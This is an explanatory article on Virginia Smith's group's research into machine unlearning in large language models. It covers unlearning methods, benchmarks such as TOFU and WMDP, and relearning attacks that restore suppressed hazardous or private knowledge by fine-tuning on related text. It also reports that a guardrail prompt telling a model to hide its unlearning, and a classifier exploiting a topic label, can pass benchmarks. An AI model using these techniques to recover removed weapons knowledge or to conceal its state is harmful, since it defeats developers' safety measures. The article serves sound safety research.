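# Virginia Smith on the limits of unlearning in large language models

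## Virginia Smith and the problem of machine unlearning

Virginia Smith is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 2024 her group has tested methods for machine unlearning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These methods aim to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Large language models learn to predict the next word from trillions of words of text, and developers would like to remove some of what they learn, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge useful for building a weapon. Smith and her co-authors found that the knowledge often comes back after a little further training on related text, and that the field's standard tests overstate how well the methods work.

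Smith earned undergraduate degrees in mathematics and computer science at the University of Virginia, according to TWIML's *Virginia Smith*, a profile on a machine learning podcast's site. She then completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and held a postdoctoral post at Stanford. By April 2025 she was Carnegie Mellon's Leonardo Associate Professor of Machine Learning. She became known for her work on federated learning, which trains a shared model across many devices or institutions without moving their data. MIT Technology Review named her to its 2021 list of innovators under 35 for that work. According to the magazine's profile, Innovators Under 35's *Virginia Smith* (2021), the work began with a question from her doctorate about how to train a neural network on data stored across several machines.

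Smith's later work is on safety measures that developers add to existing models. In *Getting Lost in ML Safety Vibes*, an April 2025 talk at the University of Pennsylvania, she argued that unlearning and similar measures give "positive safety 'vibes' when evaluated in isolation" but are brittle inside larger systems.

Smith wrote the unlearning papers with collaborators. Shengyuan Hu, who earned a doctorate under Smith and is now a research scientist at Meta, is first author of *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the study that recovered unlearned knowledge. Pratiksha Thaker led *Position* (2024), a critique of the field's tests written with Hu and colleagues, and a study of guardrails, which are prompts or filters that change a model's answers without changing the model itself. Steven Wu, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on responsible AI, co-wrote all three papers. He and Smith co-advised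 Yiwei Fu, the second author of Hu's study.

### Why remove anything from a model

Language models memorize some of their training text and can repeat it, including social security numbers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring developers to delete the information training samples contain about a person who asks. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consider a private individual who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. They doubt that forgetting a former president would be meaningful, since presidents appear in too many documents, and they expect the right to be forgotten to be used mainly for people who appear in few.

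Copyright is another motive, because a model that has memorized a novel can reproduce passages of it. A third is safety, since a model that helps biologists with experiments could also help someone overcome the practical obstacles to building a biological weapon.

These purposes have different requirements, so a method can serve one well and be useless for the other. A deletion request concerns particular records, and a model that was never trained on those records satisfies it by definition. For someone worried about bioweapons, removing particular documents is not enough if the model can still assemble the same answer from many others. Thaker and colleagues point out more generally that the information to remove may not be located in specific data points at all.

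### Exact and approximate unlearning

The sure way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This is rarely practical for a large language model because training is very expensive, deletion requests would keep arriving, and outside researchers often cannot access the training data.

Exact unlearning guarantees removal, usually by retraining all or part of the model, and researchers have found ways to reduce the computation this takes. In SISA, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' outputs. When someone asks for a deletion, only the model trained on that record needs retraining. Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee, a bound borrowed from differential privacy on how far the altered model may differ from a retrained one. Some of their algorithms need the Hessian, a table of second derivatives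 with an entry for every pair of weights (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A model with seven billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Thaker and colleagues judge such provable methods largely inapplicable to language models because of their size and running time.

The remaining option is approximate unlearning, an update that takes less computation than retraining and is meant to imitate a model retrained without the data. The update is usually fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small dataset. Approximate unlearning comes with no guarantee, so researchers have to test whether it worked.

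### Three methods

Gradient ascent is the simplest of these updates, and many others build on it. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability p to each possible answer y. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p, on the training text. An answer with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 a loss of about 4.6. Gradient ascent runs the same machinery backwards on the unlearning data, the text whose influence or content is to go. Each step finds the direction in which a small change to the weights θ raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way along it, with η setting the size of the step:

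θ ← θ + η ∇(−log p(y | x))

Since training went downhill on this text, the thinking goes, climbing back up should roughly undo it.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss it increases has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a toy classifier, where the push on each example is proportional to 1 − p, with p being the probability the model gives to the unwanted answer. The push is weak while the model is confident in that answer and stays at full strength once p is close to zero, so the procedure pushes hardest on the examples that no longer need it. In one of their experiments, the model's general performance soon fell to zero, its unlearning score improved briefly before falling too, and it ended up producing gibberish. They named this catastrophic collapse. To limit unwanted changes to the model, developers commonly add a second term to the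 loss that either rewards correct answers on text the model should retain (gradient difference) or penalizes drift from the original model's answers on that text (KL minimization).

Negative preference optimization, Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, borrows from a technique that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here there is only a rejected answer, the original text. Let r be the probability the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. The method minimizes the average of

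(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer sets. The resulting push on the weights is the push of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r equals 1, the multiplier is 1, and the two methods are identical. With β at 1, by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the multiplier is down to about 0.02 and training has all but stopped on that example. As β shrinks toward zero the brake disappears and gradient ascent returns.

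Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, their method approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. It was also the first to give reasonable results when removing half of a test dataset, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth. The tradeoff is that it removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent, as *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found when comparing the two.

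Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took a different route with representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, its representation of the text, and passes them to the next. RMU ignores the probabilities of answers and scrambles these numbers instead:

1. The developer picks a layer, draws a random direction u and scales it by a constant c. The resulting vector stays fixed throughout.
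2. The model reads unlearning data x, and the program measures how far its representation h(x) at that layer lies from c·u.
3. The model reads text z that it should keep, and the program measures how far h(z) lies from h₀(z), the representation in an untouched copy of the original model.
4. Training adjusts the weights to shrink both distances, with α setting the balance between them:

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(z) − h₀(z)‖²

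*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how to construct the random vector, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) adds that the changes are confined to a small window of layers. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the hazardous passage was about, while the signal from ordinary text stays almost unchanged.

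None of these three objectives measures whether the information is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization make particular strings of words less likely, and RMU disturbs how the model processes particular kinds of text. Researchers have mostly used benchmarks to judge whether the knowledge is gone.

### Three benchmarks

An unlearning benchmark usually has a forget set, with test questions about information the model should lose, and a retain set, with questions about information it should keep. A good method lowers performance on the forget set without affecting performance on the retain set. Both sets are necessary because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question would pass the forget set test.

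TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, comes from another Carnegie Mellon group. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all. In an early trial with no attributes specified, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance. They then fine-tuned existing models on the whole set. The task is to remove what a model has learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, using computation that grows only in proportion to the number of examples to forget.

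Because the authors exist nowhere else, the researchers know precisely where the model learned about them. They can also fine-tune a second model that never saw the chosen authors, a comparison that isn't feasible with real training data. TOFU tests forgetting with a truth ratio, the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded version of the true one. A model that knows the fact should have a low ratio. Rewording the true answer catches a model that has stopped reciting the exact sentence but still favors its content. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the model that never saw the chosen authors.

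To test what should survive unlearning, TOFU uses questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors, and the world in general, which show damage at increasing distances from the target. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists these sets as having 400, 100 and 117 questions. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried unlearned effectively. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed, and *R-TOFU* (2025) extends it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

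Who's Harry Potter is older and looser. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published it in 2023 as both a method and a test. The method fine-tunes the model on text from the books with alternative labels, so that the model learns to predict something plausible and generic where the original has a telling name. The test consists of 300 questions about the series, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 5. Standard exams of common sense and general knowledge check for damage to the model's other abilities. Hu and colleagues applied the method to a copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and asked it which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The answer was Hermione Granger before unlearning and "Emily" afterwards.

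WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests unlearning for safety. Its forget set holds expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which stand in for the knowledge an attacker would need. The biology part has 1,273 questions (*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, 2025). The retain questions come from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and include neighboring subjects such as college biology, virology and computer security. The score is accuracy, and random guessing gets about 25% because each question has four options. Because the target is a field of knowledge with no list of training records, WMDP has no equivalent of TOFU's second model for comparison. Like TOFU, WMDP remains in use, and *ICCU* (2026) tests on both.

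One TOFU item shows what successful unlearning would look like. The model has to complete a sentence that lists the most famous books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, as "Promise by the Seine" and one other. Hu and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. After fine-tuning on TOFU, it gave the right title, "Le Petit Sultan". They then used gradient ascent to remove ten authors, including Al-Kuwaiti, and the model completed the sentence with "Tensor Law" instead.

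"Tensor Law" is the kind of answer one would hope for from a model that has forgotten the title, but a model that still holds the title and has only stopped producing it could just as well give that answer. A model that had never read about Al-Kuwaiti would have to guess, and it would give the true title no more weight than an invented one, however the question was phrased. It would also still answer correctly about the 190 authors it was supposed to keep. Hu and colleagues got "Le Petit Sultan" back by fine-tuning the model on related text in which the title never appears.

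## Restoring unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on related text

The text that restored "Le Petit Sultan" covered the ten authors the model had unlearned and named only one book by each. For Al-Kuwaiti it was "Promise by the Seine", which the test question already mentions. Hu and colleagues call this relearning: fine-tuning an unlearned model so that removed knowledge returns, though the new data does not contain it. They posted the study in June 2024 as *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025 as *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*

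### The attacker and the controls

In this threat model, the adversary can fine-tune the unlearned model, either on their own computers or through a company's fine-tuning service, which never reveals the weights. They have no copy of the original model and don't know exactly what the unlearning data contained. They train on public material about the subject or, where none exists, as with TOFU's invented authors, on a small part of the unlearning data.

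The fine-tuning text must not contain the answers to the test questions, because any model can learn an answer such as a book title by reading it. Some earlier tests were open to this objection. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then measured how familiar it was with Harry Potter.

To rule out ordinary learning, Hu and colleagues gave the same text to models that had never learned the target. A fresh copy of Phi-1.5 produced none of the missing TOFU titles, however long they trained it. The unlearned model succeeded 40% of the time after 30 steps of the same training. They ran similar checks for two further experiments, on copyrighted passages and lists of names, and again the fresh model learned nothing useful from the text.

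They report no such control for the "Hermione Granger" test or for WMDP, where the base models' original training data already covered the subject. For WMDP, they told GPT-4 to write general background on the terms in each question without giving the answer, then to check the text and delete any answer it found. This is weaker evidence because it depends on GPT-4 catching every hint.

### Harry Potter and WMDP

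For the "Hermione Granger" test, Hu and colleagues took one of the novels, deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", and fine-tuned the unlearned Llama 2 on the rest. They then asked it ten questions whose answer is Hermione. When asked who defended the house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before this fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after 400 steps of it.

After 1,600 steps the model answered "Dolores Umbridge". Its answer to the Al-Kuwaiti question changed in the same way, with a wrong title after 15 steps, the right one after 30 and another wrong one after 48. An adversary who didn't know the answer would have trouble telling which version of the model was right. When unlearning was shallow (only a few steps), the attack recovered the missing keywords more than 70% of the time. Deeper unlearning made recovery harder.

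In the copyright test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 until it had memorized an eight-paragraph excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then applied unlearning to remove it. They next fine-tuned the unlearned model on a short GPT-written profile of Harry, Ron and Hermione that shared no passage with the excerpt. They gave the model the first half of each of 15 passages and scored its continuation with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of a reference text reappears in order. Scores rose well above those of the unlearned model, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, and some continuations matched the original word for word. A model that had never memorized the excerpt scored 0.145 before fine-tuning on the profile and 0.141 after it. Recovery was uneven, and in one case the relearned model continued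 a passage with memorized text from elsewhere in the excerpt.

On WMDP, Hu and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from about 70 questions and had GPT-4 grade the written answers from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent lowered the average score to 1.27, and relearning on harmless public information raised it to 6.2. In a separate setting, they unlearned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The original model scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the score to between 1 and 1.7, and relearning raised it to between 5 and 5.2 for all three. The grades measure how well an answer addresses the question, so a high grade doesn't prove that the answer would work in a laboratory.

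### How "Anthony" brings back "Mark"

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization make a text less likely one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves the associations between parts of the text in place, so restoring one part can restore another. They tested the idea on lists of common first names:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the lists until it had memorized them. Some lists repeated the pair "Anthony Mark" at several positions.
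2. They unlearned those lists until the model never produced the pair.
3. They cut each unlearned list off right after "Anthony" and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in the new data.
4. They gave the model 100 new lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced "Mark" next.

During step 3 the model's loss on "Anthony" fell, as it must when training on that name. Its loss on "Mark" fell too, although no training example rewarded it. How often the pair came back depended on how many times the model had originally seen it:

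| Relearning steps | 1 repetition of the pair | 3 repetitions | 5 repetitions | 7 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The model never recovered a pair it had seen only once, which suggests that an isolated fact is harder to restore than one seen repeatedly in the same context. Real text is messier than a list of names, so the experiment is best read as an illustration of one way relearning can happen.

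The researchers used the same setup to vary how closely the new text resembled the old. Fine-tuning on English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. Lists of English women's names restored it 20% of the time, and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time, no better than gibberish. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, accuracy after gradient ascent was 24.7%, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning on relevant background text raised it to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German, while gibberish raised it only to 25.1%.

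### Limits of the attack

None of the models had more than about eight billion weights. The attack needs fine-tuning access, so someone who can only type questions into a chatbot cannot use it. Hu and colleagues note that a prompt filter or guardrail could block the questions even after the knowledge has returned, though an adversary who has the weights can run the model without one.

After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a layer's representations, relearning restored most of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but little of the ability to write answers. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 52% to 31% under unlearning, and relearning brought it back to 48%. The score for written answers fell from 5.9 to 1.9, and relearning raised it only to 2.2. The relearned model mostly repeated one token when it had to write, but a multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of the listed answers.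 When the researchers set the scrambled layer to zero before relearning, the score for written answers rose to 4.8 and multiple-choice accuracy dropped to 40%, but the adversary has to know which layer to reset.

### Suppression or removal

Hu and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods fail to remove memorized information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition that makes this claim precise. Suppose a model has to unlearn whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, with θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer,

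I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. Any method that leaves a trace of the answer in the weights has hidden it.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on those 157 after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods they tried, including RMU and gradient difference. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent the recovery, even when it ruined the model's performance on facts it was supposed to keep.

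Their adversary has four-fifths of the removed facts, far more than Hu's, but because the facts are independent, the test better addresses the worry about ordinary learning. They also found that knowledge added by fine-tuning behaves differently from knowledge learned in original training. When they taught a model invented birthdays and then unlearned them, recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, though it was high for RMU. Hu's best-controlled tests all used knowledge added by fine-tuning, so they may understate how easily knowledge from original training comes back. This comparison rests on one dataset of birthdays.

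Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) needed even less data in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material recovered most of the capabilities that RMU had suppressed. The researchers question whether unlearning has any advantage over ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse.

Whether removal is the right goal depends on the purpose. Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that if a model is dangerous because of facts it has memorized, deleting those facts ends the danger. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach, but they aim for removal because researchers have repeatedly overestimated that difficulty.

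Other researchers doubt some of the evidence for recovery. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some tests add substantial new information to the model and so reteach it what it had lost. The paper concludes that current tests may both overstate and understate unlearning. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, found that only 40–47% of recovered multiple-choice answers looked genuine when the model had to write them out.

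Fine-tuning can also repair a model that unlearning has broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked models of up to 32 billion weights. In one model that had collapsed after gradient ascent, accuracy on the unlearned material rose by 17 percentage points, but general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%. Most of the other sizable recoveries came from models that had not collapsed.

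Hu's main results hold up fairly well against these objections. With the fresh-model controls, Hu answers the re-teaching objection for TOFU and the copyrighted passages. Relearning also wasn't repairing a broken model. In the June 2024 version of the study, gradient ascent lowered the model's score on a test of general conversation only from 7.3 to 7.1 out of 10, while its WMDP score fell from 5.4 to 1.7. Relearning brought the WMDP score back to 5.2 and left the conversation score at 6.8.

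### Topic or sentence form

Hu and colleagues treated relatedness mainly as shared subject matter, and Smith's group later built relearning datasets for its BLUR benchmark on that view. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that sentence form matters more. They note that BLUR's datasets differ in size, so models trained longer on the more relevant ones. When they equalized the number of training steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as relevant text.

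In their own experiment, they unlearned ten TOFU authors and tested whether the model could name an author from a birthplace and birth date. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions asking for different authors' names in nearly the same words as the test. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though they contained the names the model had to produce. The similarly worded questions restored the names within a few steps.

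Yoon and colleagues attribute this recovery to stock phrases in TOFU's answers, such as "The full name of the author is". During unlearning, the model's loss rose faster on these phrases than on the names. Fine-tuning on similar sentences restores the phrases, and the model then produces the names again. As a defense, they paraphrased the unlearning data in many ways before unlearning, which forced the model to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, fine-tuning no longer restored the names. The model also retained more of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

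Hu's results only partly fit this account. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" failed where English text succeeded, as one would expect if form matters. But German background text restored nearly as much WMDP accuracy as English, even though German sentences look little like the English questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also found that a few examples from the unlearned field or a related one fully restored the knowledge and that irrelevant examples did not, which is hard to reconcile with Łucki's result using ten unrelated examples. Topic and form probably both contribute, in proportions that vary with the method and the test. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods and found that vulnerability to fine-tuning within the unlearned field differs substantially from vulnerability to fine-tuning outside it. A defense that withstands one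 kind of attack therefore still has to be tested against the other.

### Building models that resist

Sharpness-aware training is one of the main defenses. Negative preference optimization tends to leave a model where a small change to its weights undoes the unlearning. The sharpness-aware version looks for weights where unlearning survives the worst small change δ, up to a size ρ:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

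Here L is the unlearning loss, and developers add a term to protect other knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), this matches the resistance of TAR, an earlier method that rehearses attacks during training and takes a lot of computation. But TAR is a weak standard of comparison, because Deeb and Roger note that its own creators had broken it with fine-tuning that changes only a few weights.

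In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues looked for a property of a model's weights that predicts how well it resists having unlearned knowledge restored. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. After unlearning unusual pictures of airplanes, several models classified about half of them correctly. When these models were fine-tuned on only the pictures they were meant to keep, this rose to nearly 100%, while a retrained model stayed near 50%. The models whose weights had moved farthest from the original resisted best, so the researchers built methods that push the weights away, including one that adds random noise. These methods resisted well but had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. TAR added no resistance in their tests.

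In language models, distance is a poor predictor of how much knowledge returns. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance Is Not Enough* that random damage also moves a model far from where it started. Their alternative score is high when unlearning has changed weights that matter more for the unlearning data than for everything else. Fine-tuning barely moves a weight that the new text doesn't activate, so a change made there should survive. Across 30 unlearned models, the score's rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78 (−1 would be perfect prediction), compared with −0.36 for distance.

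They then built a defense that prunes such weights, setting them to zero, and tested it on TOFU with a one-billion-weight Llama model. The attack used both unlearning data and text the model should keep. On a 0-to-1 measure of how readily a model produced memorized answers, the attack raised the score from 0.11 to 0.74 for RMU, from 0.10 to 0.20 for the pruned model, and from 0.06 to 0.07 for a model retrained without the unlearning data. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, a pruned 14-billion-weight model regained nothing from fine-tuning on unrelated text, but pruning had lowered its score on a general academic exam from 79% to 67%.

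*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the model's representations. These vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others. Existing methods mostly alter the strong directions, where fine-tuning easily reverses the change. Concentrating the change on the weak directions substantially reduced the recovery of unlearned knowledge on WMDP.

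Unlearning methods have become more resistant to relearning since 2024, but none of these methods has been shown to match retraining in a language model. Models unlearned with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) recover the removed knowledge more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, but still fall short of a retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) had the best results in its comparison on TOFU before any attack, but performed worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the unlearning data.

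*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one, so that whatever remains hidden in the old weights is not copied directly. This comes closer to retraining from scratch. In the paper's experiments, the new model took as many training steps as the original had. For a large language model, that is much of the computation that approximate unlearning was supposed to avoid.

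## Why scores on unlearning benchmarks mislead

Relearning requires an adversary who can fine-tune the model, but Smith and her co-authors found that benchmark scores can also mislead when nobody has modified the model since the unlearning. Their first evidence came from guardrails, which scored well even though they remove nothing from a model.

### Guardrails as a baseline

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tried simple guardrails on the three main benchmarks. For Who's Harry Potter, they began every question with an instruction to answer as if the model had never known the books, ending with "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." The instruction halved the familiarity score of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, although 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 beat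 all the fine-tuned models, largely by refusing to answer.

The prompt lowered the small model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense that has nothing to do with Harry Potter, from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered it only to 0.557. The prompt made little difference on two of the other three general tests.

On TOFU the prompt didn't change the model's answers at all, so the researchers had a second model check each answer and filter out any that contained information about the authors the system was supposed to forget. With GPT-4 as the filter, the system refused 92% to 98% of the forget questions and still answered more than 99% of the retain questions correctly. Llama 2, given ten names to watch for, blocked nearly everything, including about 90% of the answers it should have let through. A small classifier trained for the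 purpose did almost as well as GPT-4.

WMDP's answers are single letters, so a filter can't screen them by content. The filter instead classified each question by whether it would suit a general college exam, and the model gave a random wrong answer if it would not. On the biology questions, the filter lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5%, while RMU lowered it to 31.2%. On the chemistry questions, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, while RMU left it unchanged.

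A guardrail doesn't meet any definition of unlearning that concerns the weights. Thaker and colleagues argue that it can still be enough when users can only query the model. If a company published the weights before someone asked for a deletion, no later change can remove the data from the released copies. If it never publishes them, users see only answers, and a guardrail can change those as effectively as fine-tuning can. The argument doesn't cover developers who unlearn first and publish the weights afterwards, which is where relearning matters most. It also depends on users asking ordinary questions and not trying to trick the model. The researchers expect guardrails to become slower and less reliable as deletion requests accumulate.

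Smith and her coauthors mainly criticized the benchmarks. Most unlearning researchers measure only a model's answers, so they can't tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or has just been instructed not to reveal it.

### Questions that touch both sets

In the position paper, posted in October 2024, Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from that year. Of these papers, 82% evaluated unlearning with a forget set and a retain set, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. The creators of these benchmarks had warned against reading too much into the scores. Li and colleagues wrote that testing only on WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but several research groups did so anyway.

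Thaker and colleagues then changed the questions slightly. They assumed a benign user who asks sensible questions in English about the benchmark's subject. Each question in TOFU concerns one author, from either the forget set or the retain set. The researchers put two such questions into one prompt. One asked who was born in Astana on February 7, 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should forget), and the other asked who was born in Accra on July 17, 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should remember).

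| Model | Abilov, to forget | Ampomah, to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the unlearning data | gives no name and a wrong genre | correct |
| Preference optimization | refuses | refuses |
| ECO | correct | correct |

Preference optimization, one of TOFU's baseline methods, trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. ECO uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions and garbles them before the model processes them. Both did well when the questions were asked separately. Across many prompts that paired a forget-set question with one about an author the model should remember, both gave much worse answers to the latter, usually because they refused the whole prompt. Pairing the questions hardly affected gradient ascent, but its answers were worse to begin with. Ranking the methods on separate questions therefore hides a strength of the simplest method as well as weaknesses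 of the others.

For WMDP, the researchers took harmless multiple-choice questions from the retain set and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", which is common in the unlearning data. They dropped questions where the new option could have been correct. If anything, the change should make the questions easier, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every subject. One hazardous term in a harmless question seems enough to trigger RMU's scrambling.

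Real knowledge doesn't divide neatly into facts to forget and facts to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested unlearning on encyclopedic facts and found that a model can use related facts it still has to infer one that appears to be gone, even when its confidence in those related facts is low.

### Methods that fit the test

The position paper also shows how easily a method can exploit a benchmark's format. Nearly every TOFU question or answer contains the full name of the author it is about. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches both the question and the answer for names on the forget list and replaces the answer with an apology if it finds one. The filter refused every forget question when the list had 2 or 10 authors and 99.7% of them when it had 20, and it answered every retain question correctly. In the single miss, only the author's last name appeared. The filter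 would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, because a retrained model doesn't apologize. But many researchers report only simple accuracy, on which the filter scores almost perfectly.

ECO's success on WMDP depended on a similar accident. For the first version, from June 2024, ECO's developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the unlearning data supplied with it. The testing software puts a line naming the topic before each question. Retain topics often include the word "college", as in "college biology", but forget topics never do, and the classifier had learned to detect that word. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier's accuracy fell from perfect to 37%, worse than a coin toss.

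They trained their own classifier to see whether a fair version could work. When trained on WMDP's scientific articles, it did no better than chance on the questions, which look nothing like the articles. When trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, it lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%. That is about the same as RMU, the benchmark's main baseline, so a developer can match RMU's biology score without removing any biology knowledge from the model.

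The Real World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (RWKU) tests whether a method can remove what a model knows about 200 famous people while preserving "neighboring" knowledge, but it doesn't specify any training data to remove. Nobody can therefore work out what a model trained without that data would know, or whether the two goals are compatible. None of the benchmark's own baseline methods did well on both.

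### Recommendations

Thaker and colleagues want benchmarks to specify the unlearning data and hold back some questions, in formats developers haven't seen, so that it is harder to fit the test. They suggest focusing on data a model learned in fine-tuning, as in TOFU, because researchers can feasibly retrain without it and compare. They also recommend membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data.

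They would restrict the word "unlearning" to removing the influence of specific training data, and call the suppression of a whole topic "censorship" or "alignment". By that definition, WMDP isn't an unlearning benchmark. Usage has not settled, though. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reverses this, calling the removal of particular data "untraining" and the removal of a concept "unlearning".

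Every paper should also state its threat model, including whether users ask ordinary questions or try to break the system, whether they can download and fine-tune the weights, and whether they see the model's probabilities or only its text. It should also state whether users have kept an earlier version of the model, because comparing the two can reveal what the developer removed. Otherwise, researchers test every method against every attack, including those it was never meant to withstand.

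Thaker and colleagues also make recommendations that go beyond benchmarks. They call for exact unlearning that needs less compute, along the lines of SISA. They favor privacy by construction, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a model. This can noticeably reduce the model's performance, especially when it has to cover many records. They also want a formal definition of unlearning, perhaps based on mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used in theirs. For privacy, they believe that even exhaustive benchmarking will not be enough without formal guarantees. Smith's complaint in her April 2025 talk about safety measures that look good only in isolation is consistent with this view.

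### BLUR

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), again including Thaker, Wu and Smith, built a benchmark called BLUR from this critique. It adds paired questions, swapped options and relearning text to existing benchmarks. One pair combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with one about the name of a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, a different series. Some questions can't be split into a part to forget and a part to retain. A model that has unlearned bioweapons could reasonably treat a question about Botox for migraines as one about medicine or one about botulinum toxin.

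Hu and colleagues used ROUGE-L to measure how much of the original model's answer to the retain question remained after unlearning. For Harry Potter with gradient ascent, the score was 0.31 when the retain question was asked alone and 0.14 when it was asked in a pair. For RWKU with negative preference optimization, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.05.

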